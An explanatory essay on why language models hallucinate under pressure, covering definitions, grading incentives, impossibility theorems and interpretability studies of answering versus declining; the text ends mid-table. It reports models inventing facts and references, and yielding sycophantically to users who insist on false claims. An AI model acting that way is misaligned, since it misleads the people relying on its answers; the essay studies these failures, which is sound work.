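# Hallucination under pressure in language models, and whether system design can make it hard

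## What hallucination under pressure is

A hallucination is a confident statement by a language model that is false, or that is supported by neither the model's knowledge nor the material it was given. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports how three popular chatbots answered the question "What does PGGB stand for?" on 11 November 2025. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude gave "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which doesn't match the letters and which it described as a fund on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong (a diagram in the paper gives a real expansion, Production Guild of Great Britain). None of the chatbots searched the web, and none said "I don't know" or asked where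 the letters came from, as a reliable human assistant would have.

Pressure is anything that makes an answer more likely when the model lacks grounds for one. The PGGB question applies a little pressure because its wording presupposes that the letters stand for something. A physician who tells the model that it cannot refuse applies much more, as does a form with a required field. Developers can try to change how the model responds to pressure, or they can build something around the model that catches invented answers before anyone reads them. How well either approach works is an empirical question, and much of the disagreement about it comes from loose use of a few terms.

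### How a language model comes to answer

A language model is a program that gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. In pretraining, the first of two stages in making one, developers adjust the model's numerical weights until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that nobody marks the sentences in that text as true or false, so the model has only examples of fluent language to learn from. The weights also store facts from the text, which researchers call parametric knowledge. To write a reply, the program picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats the step, without looking anything up. The core of the statistical argument that pretrained models will guess is that some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, don't follow patterns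 a model can learn, as spelling and grammar do.

The second stage is post-training. Developers reward the model for replies that people find helpful and that follow instructions, most often through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses human ratings of replies to adjust the weights further. A model can also learn at this stage to say that it doesn't know, and Kalai and colleagues accept that such techniques have cut hallucination a good deal. But *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, warns that post-training also induces sycophancy, a systematic tendency to agree with users and avoid contradicting them. A finished chatbot has therefore been trained both to admit ignorance and to give people what they ask for, and under pressure the two conflict.

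### The terms, with examples

A confabulation is a hallucination that fills a gap in knowledge with an invented specific, such as a date, a court case or a test score. When OpenAI asked a widely used chatbot for Adam Kalai's birthday, the chatbot gave three different dates, all wrong. The term comes from neurology, where it describes how patients with damaged memories fill the gaps without meaning to deceive anyone. Other hallucinations repeat common mistakes instead of inventing specifics, as when a model says that water boils at 100 degrees everywhere.

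Abstention is declining to answer, whether by saying "I don't know" or by returning an empty field. Abstaining when the model could have answered correctly is an error called a false abstention. In *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, Hintsanen (2026) instructed GPT-4o to abstain when evidence was insufficient, and it declined one of ten questions that the supplied text answered.

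A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that turn out right. Kalai and colleagues use the familiar example of a weather forecaster: it should rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. Confidence also matters to the definition of hallucination, because a model that gives a number and adds that the number is almost certainly wrong has guessed openly, and a reader can discount the guess.

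An unanswerable question is one whose answer can't be determined from the model's knowledge and the material supplied. It is hard to be sure that a question is unanswerable, because the model may have picked up a clue that the experimenter missed. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (De and Pavuluri, 2026) presents an unusually clear case. It uses recordings of volunteers who held one hand in cold or warm water while reading neutral sentences aloud, such as "The birch canoe slid on the smooth planks." The volunteers reported their pain only in separate statements. De and Pavuluri gave language models a written transcript of a single utterance and asked for a pain score from 1 to 10. To test whether the neutral sentences held any clue, they trained the same simple classifier once on the sound of the voice and once on the words. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored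 0.622 with the sound and 0.489 with the words. The random order in which volunteers received their sentences is probably a stronger guarantee, since a simple classifier can miss clues. The transcript of the canoe sentence gives no basis for any score, so the correct response is to abstain.

A statement is grounded if an identifiable source supports it. In the same recordings, a pain score of 4 is grounded if the volunteer says in the transcript that their pain right now is four.

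### False and unsupported

Studies of hallucination count either false statements or ungrounded ones, and a statement can be one without being the other. OpenAI defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements". *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) defines them purely by groundedness, as output that neither the model's parametric knowledge nor the documents it was given support. It treats faulty reasoning and stale training data as separate failures. Surveys make a similar distinction under other names. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) separates factuality hallucinations, which conflict with real-world facts, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the prompt or the material provided. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that several such schemes overlap without matching, which makes benchmarks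 hard to compare. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces the disagreement to what each definition uses as its reference for truth.

The pain recordings show why it matters whether we count false statements or unsupported ones. About 47% of the utterances carried the lowest pain level, so a model that answered "1" to every neutral sentence would be right nearly half the time without grounds for any of its answers. Counting only false statements would miss those lucky guesses. An answer can also be grounded but false, as when the speech recogniser mishears a number and the model copies it faithfully. For clinical or legal work, counting unsupported statements seems more useful, because a reader cannot tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one. It is not sufficient, though, since a well-supported error can do just as much harm.

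### Where the pressure comes from

Some of the pressure comes from how models are tested, long before a user types anything. Most tests of language models award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so a guess can only help the score. In OpenAI's example, a model asked for someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point if it guesses "September 10" and no chance if it says "I don't know". Developers use such scores to choose between training methods and model versions, and a tendency to guess can survive that selection.

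Templates are a second source of pressure. Commercial software often asks a model to fill in a template with named fields and a fixed list of permitted values, because another program has to read the result. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) showed models a social-media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but none of the replies' text, and asked how people were reacting. When GPT-5.5 answered in prose, it declined to characterise the reaction in 98% of trials. When it had to fill in a template with a compulsory sentiment field and no option for "not enough evidence", it invented an answer in all 40 trials. The post and the question were the same in both conditions, so the template is the likely cause.

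Pressure can also come from a user who insists. De and Pavuluri wrote one prompt on behalf of an attending physician who needs a rating immediately, with the words "Refusing or abstaining is not an option in this workflow". Their template allowed an empty score, so the pressure came from the request rather than the form. In *Conduct Under Pressure*, Parikh (2026) studied a slower kind of pressure, in which a user repeats a demand over four turns and does not accept the answer. In one scene, a user who claims to teach maths insists that 5 × 9 is 54 and becomes contemptuous. Across 60 models, the newer and more capable ones gave in less often. That is encouraging, but only two of Parikh's nine scenes center on a false fact. In the others, users ask for things like a fake doctor's note or approval of a bad business plan, so the rate of giving in is not a hallucination rate.

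The pressure can also come from a false or unfounded premise in the question, even if the user doesn't insist on an answer. The data scientist Teresa Kubacka asked an early version of ChatGPT about the "cycloidal inverted electromagnon", a phenomenon she had made up, and received an explanation with plausible citations. In a clinical example from De and Pavuluri's prompts, the user mentions intake notes of significant pain and asks the model to confirm the current pain level from the canoe sentence.

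Long conversations add pressure more gradually. The model predicts each reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, so it can build on a detail in the third turn that it invented in the second. Fan and colleagues found that hallucinations increased in later turns and attribute the increase to early errors carrying forward.

### Discouraged and structurally difficult

In this field, "architecture" can mean either the network itself, with its layers, weights and method of computing the next word, or the system that developers build around it. That system may include retrieval, which fetches documents when a question is asked and gives them to the model, or an external memory, a store outside the ordinary weights that the model can read and sometimes write to while it works. It may also include a structured check, a fixed step that tests the answer before release and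 that the model does not control. A gate is a structured check that blocks an answer when its support score misses a set threshold. A claim that "architecture" can or cannot prevent hallucination is unclear unless the writer specifies which meaning is intended.

A failure by a model is structurally difficult when it can occur only if a check outside the model's control also fails. Suppose a researcher wants a reading list without invented references. Telling the model in the prompt to list only real publications discourages invention and may work well, but it relies on the same model that writes the references, so a single failure puts a fake in front of the reader. Alternatively, a program can look up every reference in the draft in a database of publications and delete any that are absent. A fake then reaches the reader only if the model invents it and the lookup fails to catch it.

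The gain depends on how good the check is. If a model invents one reference in ten, and the lookup passes one invention in twenty, then one in two hundred of the draft's references is a fake that gets through. The lookup's error rate has to be measured on that model's own inventions. *CheckIfExist* (2026), which presents an open-source tool for looking references up in several databases, describes fakes that are slight alterations of real papers, with a paraphrased title or with an author's initials expanded into guessed first names. A lenient matching rule will let many of these through, but tightening it will delete real references that contain a typing error.

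Real papers can also be lost because nobody has indexed them in a database yet, as *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) notes. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) uses a program that compares each reference with records in two scholarly databases, Crossref and Semantic Scholar, and labels it existing, unresolved or fabricated according to how closely it matches. In a hand check of 100 references, the label "existing" was right 97% of the time and "fabricated" 88% of the time. If every reference labelled "fabricated" were deleted, roughly one in eight deletions would be a mistake.

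The lookup tests only whether a publication exists. Fan and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly cited a real paper on SimpleQA, a set of factual test questions, but claimed that the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper stresses that the answers should not change over time. That reference would pass any database search. Deleting references that fail the lookup makes invented references structurally difficult but does not prevent misdescribed ones, so "structurally difficult" only makes sense when applied to a named failure.

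Hintsanen compared an instruction to abstain with a gate outside the model, using 100 questions with no supporting text. The gate scored each answer on how consistent it was across repeated attempts and how much of it could be traced to the supplied text. With the instruction, GPT-4o declined all 100 questions, but the older GPT-3.5-turbo declined only 62. The gate blocked all 100 of GPT-3.5-turbo's answers, though this result somewhat overstates how well it works, since the test counted every answer as a hallucination, including any that happened to be true. When two supplied sources contradicted each other, GPT-4o tended to pick one and stick to it, and the gate let seven of ten such answers through. Instructions can also fail when another part of the system overrides them. In Usman's experiments, a rule against inferring sentiment worked well in prose but made no difference for four of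 six models once the template had compulsory fields.

There are several kinds of evidence. Mathematical results show which errors must arise under stated assumptions, but not how often a given product makes them. Studies of a model's internals can identify the computations that lead it to answer or decline, at least for the model and questions studied. Prompt experiments can isolate a cause by changing one thing at a time, as Usman did with the template, and training experiments can show whether different rewards produce different habits. Trials of retrieval, memory and output checks measure how many errors each addition removes and how many correct answers are lost as a result. Benchmarks allow comparison between models, provided they count the same thing. Audits and incident records come closest to ordinary use, but incident records seldom show how many answers went unchecked, so they can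 establish that a harm occurs but not how often.

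## What theory says about why models guess

Kalai and colleagues explain guessing in two stages. Pretraining produces a model that makes up facts it had no way to learn, even if the training text contains no errors. Right-or-wrong grading then favours models that keep guessing. The first claim follows from a theorem about pretrained models, and the second from a short argument about test scores. Neither claim implies that hallucination is unavoidable, although other researchers claim to have proved that it is.

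### Turning a generator into a classifier

A language model can be designed never to state a falsehood. OpenAI's 2025 preprint of the argument gives two examples: a model that answers "I don't know" to everything, and a model that recites a random document from an error-free training set. Neither comes close to matching the overall distribution of text, which is the goal of pretraining. A model that matched that distribution perfectly wouldn't err either, but training it would take a prohibitive amount of data. So a proof that pretrained models err has to apply to models that fit the text well after training on a limited amount of it.

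Kalai and colleagues reach this conclusion by comparing text generation with a task they call Is-It-Valid, in which a classifier labels statements valid or invalid. They draw half of the statements from the pretraining distribution, which they assume is free of errors, and the other half at random from a set of plausible errors, such as wrong birthdays. Any language model can serve as the classifier, because it assigns a probability to every text. A statement counts as valid if its probability exceeds 1 divided by the number of plausible errors.

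Their Theorem 1 connects the two tasks:

err ≥ 2 × mis − |V| / |E| − δ

Here err is the probability that a text generated by the model contains an error, and mis is the share of quiz items that the model misclassifies. V is the set of valid texts and E is the set of plausible errors, so |V| / |E| is the number of valid texts per plausible error. This ratio is often tiny. For a person's birthday, for example, there is one correct date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model generates texts to which it gives a probability above the cut-off and how often those texts occur in the pretraining distribution. When both subtracted terms are small, the model's error rate is at least about twice its misclassification rate.

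The proof treats the two sides of the cut-off separately. Above it, the classifier's mistakes are errors that it accepts. Each has a weight of 1/(2|E|) in the quiz, because errors make up half of the items and are all equally likely. The model generates each with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice that weight. Below the cut-off, the classifier's mistakes are valid statements that it rejects. If these are common in the pretraining distribution, a calibrated model must put about as much total probability below the cut-off as that distribution gives them. Little of this probability can go to valid statements, because there are few of them and each gets at most 1/|E|, so the rest goes to errors.

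The bound can be very tight, as in the case of a single birthday. Suppose the training data lack one person's birthday, and the model spreads its probability evenly over the 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all, including the true one. The true date makes up half of the quiz, so mis is 1/2. No date is above the cut-off, so δ is zero. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 363/364, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both of which round to 99.73%.

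A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. If the pretraining distribution always gives a date at that point, δ is 1. The right-hand side of the inequality is then negative, so the theorem still holds.

A model can therefore avoid errors by being miscalibrated, but pretraining tends to reduce miscalibration. Kalai and colleagues imagine multiplying the probabilities of all texts above the cut-off by a common factor, then rescaling so that all probabilities sum to 1. If δ isn't zero, some factor slightly above or below 1 reduces the training loss, so a well-trained model should have a δ near zero. This requirement is weak, because a model that gives every text the same probability meets it without having learned anything.

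This kind of calibration compares the model's output with the text it learned from, rather than its stated confidence with its accuracy. A chatbot that admits it doesn't know strangers' birthdays can state its confidence accurately and still have a large δ, because text that mentions a birthday usually gives the date. Kalai and colleagues use this sense of calibration when they write that aligned models "should be poorly calibrated". In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) reprint measurements of GPT-4 that are consistent with this. Its probabilities matched its accuracy on a multiple-choice test after pretraining, but matched less well after reinforcement learning. A multiple-choice test is only a rough stand-in for δ, though.

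### Facts that appear once

To get a number from the theorem, we need to know the lowest error rate a model can have on the quiz. For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues derive this from the singleton rate, the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training examples. The idea comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 20 of the last 100 birds a birdwatcher saw were each the only one of its species among the 100, the next bird has about a one in five chance of belonging to a species not among them.

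Suppose a corpus contains 100 birthday statements, 80 about Einstein and one each about 20 strangers, so the singleton rate is 20%. The next birthday in similar text has about a 20% chance of belonging to someone who isn't in the corpus. A calibrated model will still produce a date for that person, and the date will almost always be wrong. This is the reasoning behind the paper's main example, in which a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts if 20% of them appear exactly once in the pretraining data.

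This result holds even for a model that forgets nothing. In their supplement, Kalai and colleagues construct a model that answers correctly whenever the training data contained the answer, even once, and otherwise picks at random among the possible answers. It is perfectly calibrated, and its error rate is still close to the singleton rate. Its errors fall on people the data left out, not on the singletons, which only help to estimate how often the left-out people come up.

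The same model shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text isn't enough. On an unseen question, it abstains exactly as often as the training distribution does for that question. People who write about a birthday usually know the date, so the model will usually give a date even when it hasn't learned the right one.

The full bound subtracts three terms from the singleton rate and holds with a probability of at least 99%. The first is 2 divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which for birthdays is 2/364, or about half a percentage point. The second accounts for chance in sampling and equals (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples, and the third is δ. With 100 million examples, the sampling term is about 1.5 points, so a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of at least about 18%, less δ. With one million examples, that minimum falls to about 8%,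 less δ.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship in controlled simulations and found that hallucination rose roughly in a straight line with the share of facts seen once. They then deliberately miscalibrated the model by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the corpus, which halved the hallucination rate in some cases. Both results fit the theory well, but they come from small artificial corpora, and counting the facts in a commercial model's training text would be much harder.

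### Poor models and invented references

Country capitals appear in training data so often that their singleton rate is practically zero. The bound then permits an error rate of zero, and models rarely get capitals wrong. Language models are notorious for inventing references to books and articles, although these should also have a low singleton rate. Kalai and Vempala point out that even a paper nobody cites tends to appear on its authors' CVs, on institutional web pages and in several indexes.

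Kalai and colleagues attribute these inventions to a poor model. Theorem 1 holds whatever causes the misclassifications, and a classifier can fail on a regular pattern if its form is wrong for that pattern. Their simplest case is the trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the previous two. To complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He", such a model must choose between "her mind" and "his mind". The previous two words are "out of" in both sentences, so it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it has learned from. Newer models had a similar problem with spelling because they receive text as tokens rather than letters. When OpenAI asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 every time.

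For references, the pattern to be learned is a long list of titles, and a neural network is a poor model for storing it. A database filled from the same training data would hold each title exactly, but the network has to store the titles in weights that also encode everything else it has learned.

I find this diagnosis plausible, but the theorem doesn't establish it. Kalai and colleagues infer the low singleton rate from how publishing works, without counting references in a corpus. If they are right, invented references aren't statistically necessary, and a different design could eliminate them. Kalai and Vempala use the same reasoning to justify consulting a database of facts during generation, even one built entirely from the training data.

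### Why guessing pays under right-or-wrong grading

Post-training removes many of the guesses that pretraining leaves behind, and the grading argument is meant to explain why some remain. Right-or-wrong grading gives no credit for abstaining, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues also prove that such a guess always exists. If there are finitely many plausible answers and one of them earns the point, a test-taker must give at least one of them a positive chance of being right.

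Accuracy can therefore rank a worse model higher. On the SimpleQA questions, o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini scored higher on accuracy even though it made nearly four times as many errors.

The argument is hard to fault as a statement about scores, but it explains how models behave only if developers train or select models on those scores. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten influential benchmarks give no credit for abstaining, so the incentive to guess exists. But it can't be overwhelming, since GPT-5-mini declined most of the SimpleQA questions.

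When wrong answers are penalized, a guess is worth making only if its chance of being right exceeds some threshold. Jiang (2026) proved in *Answer or Abstain* that for yes-or-no questions, the option to abstain brings no worst-case gain unless that threshold exceeds one half, and that above one half the gain depends on the kind of rule the model has to learn.

### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

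Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of the singleton bound, for models that generate text without a prompt. Their example is a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. If half of such posts appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model will make up about half of the lunches it describes. Kalai and Vempala assume that each document contains at most one such fact, that the training data contain no falsehoods, and that false statements of this kind vastly outnumber true ones. They also assume that no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than the others. This last assumption fails for people with fixed habits. If Wilkins has tuna every Tuesday, a model can learn the pattern and hallucinate less.

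Kalai and Vempala's claim that language models must hallucinate applies only to calibrated models. They warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable, since post-training can reduce it, though this makes the model less calibrated.

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) claim that every language model a computer can run will inevitably hallucinate. They use diagonalisation, Georg Cantor's method for showing that some infinite sets are larger than others. They start with a list of models that a program can generate, such as all models with a certain limit on running time, and a list of all possible questions. They then define the truth so that the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model in the list is therefore wrong about at least one question. If the correct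 answer to each question also differs from the answers of all earlier models in the list, every model is wrong about infinitely many questions. To cover any other computable model, they apply the same construction to a list containing only that model.

This result assumes that each question has exactly one correct output, defines any other output as a hallucination, and assumes that the models learn only from pairs of questions and correct answers. Most importantly, the proof sets the correct answers after fixing the list of models. It therefore shows that for any such list, all the models fail in some possible world, which may not be ours.

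Some real questions cause the same trouble, though. Xu and colleagues mention entailment in first-order logic, which no algorithm can decide in general, and tasks that take too long, such as listing every string of n characters from a two-character alphabet. For n = 20 there are already more than a million strings. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) gives the general form of the undecidability argument, which goes back to Alonzo Church and Turing in the 1930s. If no program can compute the answers to a family of yes-or-no questions, any program that must say yes or no to all of them will get at least one wrong. This argument assumes that the program can't decline to answer, but not that the correct answers were chosen to defeat the model.

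### Systems that can decline

It is easy to build a system that never hallucinates if it can decline to answer. For example, a program could store a table of questions about the world's capitals, print the stored answer when a question matches an entry word for word, and otherwise print "I don't know". As long as the table is correct, the program can't state a falsehood, but it is nearly useless because it can't answer a question that is worded slightly differently. Researchers have built much more capable lookup memories, but these have the same tradeoff between errors and coverage, the share of questions that a system answers.

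The capitals program is compatible with all of these proofs. It escapes the singleton bound because it is badly miscalibrated, printing "I don't know" in reply to nearly everything, unlike the text that people write. Under the diagonal proof, it hallucinates only if we suppose that France has a different capital or count "I don't know" as a wrong answer. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They also say that their theorem about all computable models doesn't apply to systems that draw on external knowledge, although they consider it an open question whether such systems can scale to real tasks.

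Imamura shows that when a system may abstain, the impossibility becomes a limit on coverage. Some statements can be proved from the usual axioms of arithmetic, and others can be refuted. No program that always finishes can say yes to every provable statement and no to every refutable one. If such a program never errs on these statements, it must abstain on some of them. A program that may run forever can do better by searching through all possible proofs until it finds a proof or a refutation. But any practical system has a time limit, so it will sometimes have to give up too early.

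The limit doesn't apply to arithmetic with addition but no multiplication. This arithmetic is decidable, so a single program can, in principle, answer every question in it correctly. Xu and colleagues note that the time required grows doubly exponentially with the length of the question, so a fast system would still have to abstain or risk a mistake.

Other results are similar. *The Missing "I Don't Know" (2026)* cites a theorem by Bastounis showing that even an idealised consistent reasoner hallucinates infinitely often on inputs where it should say "I don't know". For free-text generation, OpenAI's preprint cites Kalavasis and colleagues, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan, who show that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data either produces invalid text or fails to produce the full range of valid text.

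Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, raise a different objection to the diagonal proofs, which is that errors on infinitely many questions can still be rare. Suppose users ask question 1 half of the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that fails on every question after the twentieth fails on infinitely many questions, but users will see a failure only about once in a million questions. Suzuki and colleagues prove that with enough correct training data, a learner can make the probability of hallucination arbitrarily small, whatever the truth is.

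Unlike the capitals program, their learner doesn't avoid hallucinating by declining to answer, since a blank reply counts as a hallucination unless a blank is an acceptable answer. Instead, it memorises the questions in its training data up to a certain length, together with their answers. This requires an impractically large amount of data, since there are more than 10^28 possible strings of 20 letters and spaces. Suzuki and colleagues present the learner purely as a device for the proof. They conclude that when hallucination is a practical problem, it is caused by the data or the algorithm, not by diagonalisation. That seems right to me, but it doesn't help much when a model is asked for a stranger's birthday that appears nowhere in the data.

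The two sides' results are compatible, because the impossibility proofs apply to systems that have to answer or have to imitate their training text, and the counterexamples are systems that don't have to do either. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether a system that declines to answer often enough to be safe would still be worth using, which can't be resolved by mathematics alone.

### From theorems to deployed models

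None of these results gives a hallucination rate for a chatbot. The singleton bound comes closest, but post-training changes δ by an unknown amount. Kalai and Vempala concede that calibration over facts may be intractable to measure, because the same fact can be worded in so many ways. Without a value for δ, nobody can tell whether the bound for a given product is 20% or zero.

The bound also depends on which questions people ask. Kalai and colleagues assume that prompts come from the same distribution as the training data, and they expect higher error rates when they don't. A clinic that asks a model about its own patients is an extreme case, because hardly any of those patients will appear in the training data. The singleton rate of the web is therefore irrelevant, and almost every specific answer would be a guess unless the model has the patient's notes.

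The theorems also don't account for a physician who keeps pressing for an answer after the model declines to give one. They do suggest why such pressure is dangerous, since it discourages abstention, the one response always available to a system without grounds for an answer. Only experiments can show how much the pressure affects a particular model.

Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model must hallucinate about a document it has been given. This is the most encouraging point for clinical and legal work. A system that can reliably check each statement against the document can filter out the unsupported ones, but their theorem doesn't provide such a check.

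## What happens inside a model when it answers without knowing

When a model answers without knowing, it may have no internal sign that it lacks the answer, or it may have a sign that doesn't change what it writes. If the sign is missing, developers need outside information, such as a document to check the answer against. If the sign is present but ineffective, they could read it directly or strengthen its effect. Experiments have found both failures. Much seems to depend on whether the question mentions something familiar.

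### Familiar and unfamiliar names

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. It keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and every layer adds to those numbers. After the last layer, the model uses the result to compute the probabilities for the next token. Researchers look in these numbers for features, which are patterns that become active when the text involves a particular concept, such as a sport. They can then strengthen or suppress a feature and see whether the output changes.

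*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used this approach on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. When the researchers gave the model the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without chat formatting, it continued with "Pickleball". When they asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, it generated an apology and a statement that it could find no definitive record of him.

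In the chat, a group of features that Lindsey and colleagues label "can't answer" was active. The chat format itself activates these features, so the model tends to decline by default. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for familiar names and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model replied "Basketball". To test this account, the researchers activated the known-answer features in the Batkin question, and the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed the same features in the Jordan question, the model sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified".

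The mechanism can also misfire without any interference. When asked to name a paper by the deep-learning researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. Some of the known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that this can happen when the model recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. The model evidently did know Karpathy's field, which made its wrong answer plausible.

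Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in three small open models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. One feature responded to known entities of all four kinds, and another to unknown ones. In Gemma 2 2B, which has about two billion weights, the unknown-entity feature responded to the made-up player "Michael Joordan" and the made-up film "20 Angry Men".

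Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and it could also make the model decline a question about a famous player. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it led the model to invent a fact about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. Ferrando and colleagues had found both features in the base version, before any chat training. Pretraining therefore seems to teach the model to distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and post-training seems to teach it to use that distinction when declining questions.

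These interventions are good evidence that the features affect whether a model declines to answer, but they had to be strong. Ferrando and colleagues added a feature at about twice the overall size of the model's own activity at that point. Lindsey and colleagues also needed strengths well above natural levels, and activating the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make the model decline the Jordan question. Their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples came from that quarter. The name-recognition mechanism is probably real, but nobody knows what share of hallucinations it explains.

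### When an error looks like a memory

The Karpathy example raises the possibility that once a familiar name has led a model to answer, nothing else inside the model marks a wrong answer as wrong. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, using 12,293 sentence completions on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. In their example, Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. That association helps a model correctly complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of", but it can also lead the model to write that he was born in Chicago.

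To identify such errors, Cheang and colleagues blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the end of the sentence. If the block changed the model's predictions more than it did for the average correct answer, they attributed the error to an association with the name. Llama 3 8B made 1,406 such errors and 7,381 errors that depended less on the name. An invented birthplace for an obscure person would usually be in the larger group.

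The researchers then trained classifiers to separate right answers from wrong ones using the model's internal numbers. They scored each classifier by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. For Llama, the best classifier scored 0.93 on errors that depended less on the name, but only 0.69 on errors driven by an association. The probability the model assigned to its own answer scored 0.49 on the association errors, no better than chance. Comparing repeated answers, as some output checks do, also did poorly at separating these errors from facts.

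Training the model to decline had the same problem. After training on errors from the larger group, Llama declined 82% of new examples, but it also declined 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. After training on association errors, it declined only 33% of new ones.

For errors like Obama's birthplace, the model mostly lacks a usable signal that its answer is wrong, because its internal states resemble those of correct recall. Cheang and colleagues recommend checking such answers against outside sources. Errors of this kind made up 16% of all Llama's errors, but about 29% of its errors on the subjects with the most Wikipedia page views. If people ask chatbots mainly about well-known subjects, the share in ordinary use could be higher than in the full test.

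### The margin between answering and declining

Some unanswerable questions do leave a clear trace inside the model. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion weights, using 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. KUQ includes questions about unsolved problems and future events. SQuAD 2.0 pairs each question with a passage that may not contain the answer. MuSiQue has questions that require several facts, and a supporting document has been removed from the unanswerable ones.

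Before writing anything, a model computes a score for every possible first token. Nguyen and colleagues listed 17 tokens that tend to open a refusal, such as "Unfortunately", "Unclear" and the "I" of "I don't know". They treated all other tokens as the start of an answer and defined the commit-abstain margin:

Δ = score of the best answering token − score of the best declining token

A positive margin means that the best answering token is more likely than the best declining one. In one example, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of +3.25 on an unanswerable question. The scores are logarithmic, so the best answering token was e^3.25, or about 26, times as likely as the best declining one. Across the models and benchmarks, the sign of the margin matched whether the model answered or declined in its full reply 97.6% of the time. Most of the exceptions were replies that began as answers and then switched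 to declining.

The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.811, ranging from 0.640 to 0.913. A mean of 0.811 means that a randomly chosen answerable question has a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one about four times in five. But the margin was still positive, favouring an answer, for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

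This shows that the models' internal states carry information about whether a question can be answered, though the models sometimes answer unanswerable questions anyway. It doesn't show that the models examine their own knowledge, because some unanswerable questions, such as those about unsolved problems or future events, may be recognisable from their wording alone.

Nguyen and colleagues then looked for the parts of the model that set the margin. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a feedforward block, which processes each token separately. They gave every head and block an adjustable gate that could reduce its output to zero. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, first while pushing all the gates open and then while pushing them closed. The parts whose gates resisted one of these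 pushes form what the paper calls the Commit-Abstain Circuit. Across models, the circuit contained a median of 5.2% of the heads and blocks.

Parts of the model that promote answering were more concentrated in the earlier layers, and parts that promote declining tended to come later. When a model correctly declined a question, the margin still rose through the first 80% of the layers and then dropped sharply. When it answered an unanswerable question, the drop came later and was too small to prevent an answer. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that commitment to an answer builds up early and that the later correction often fails to overturn it.

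The researchers tested the two groups by amplifying the output of each up to threefold. They also trained a small classifier that uses the contributions of the circuit's parts to determine whether the model should answer. The table gives average results for the ten models.

| Change to the model | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
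| Amplify the parts that promote answering | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Amplify the parts that promote declining | 19.7% | 41.5% |
| Let the added classifier decide | about 24.5% | 12.7% |

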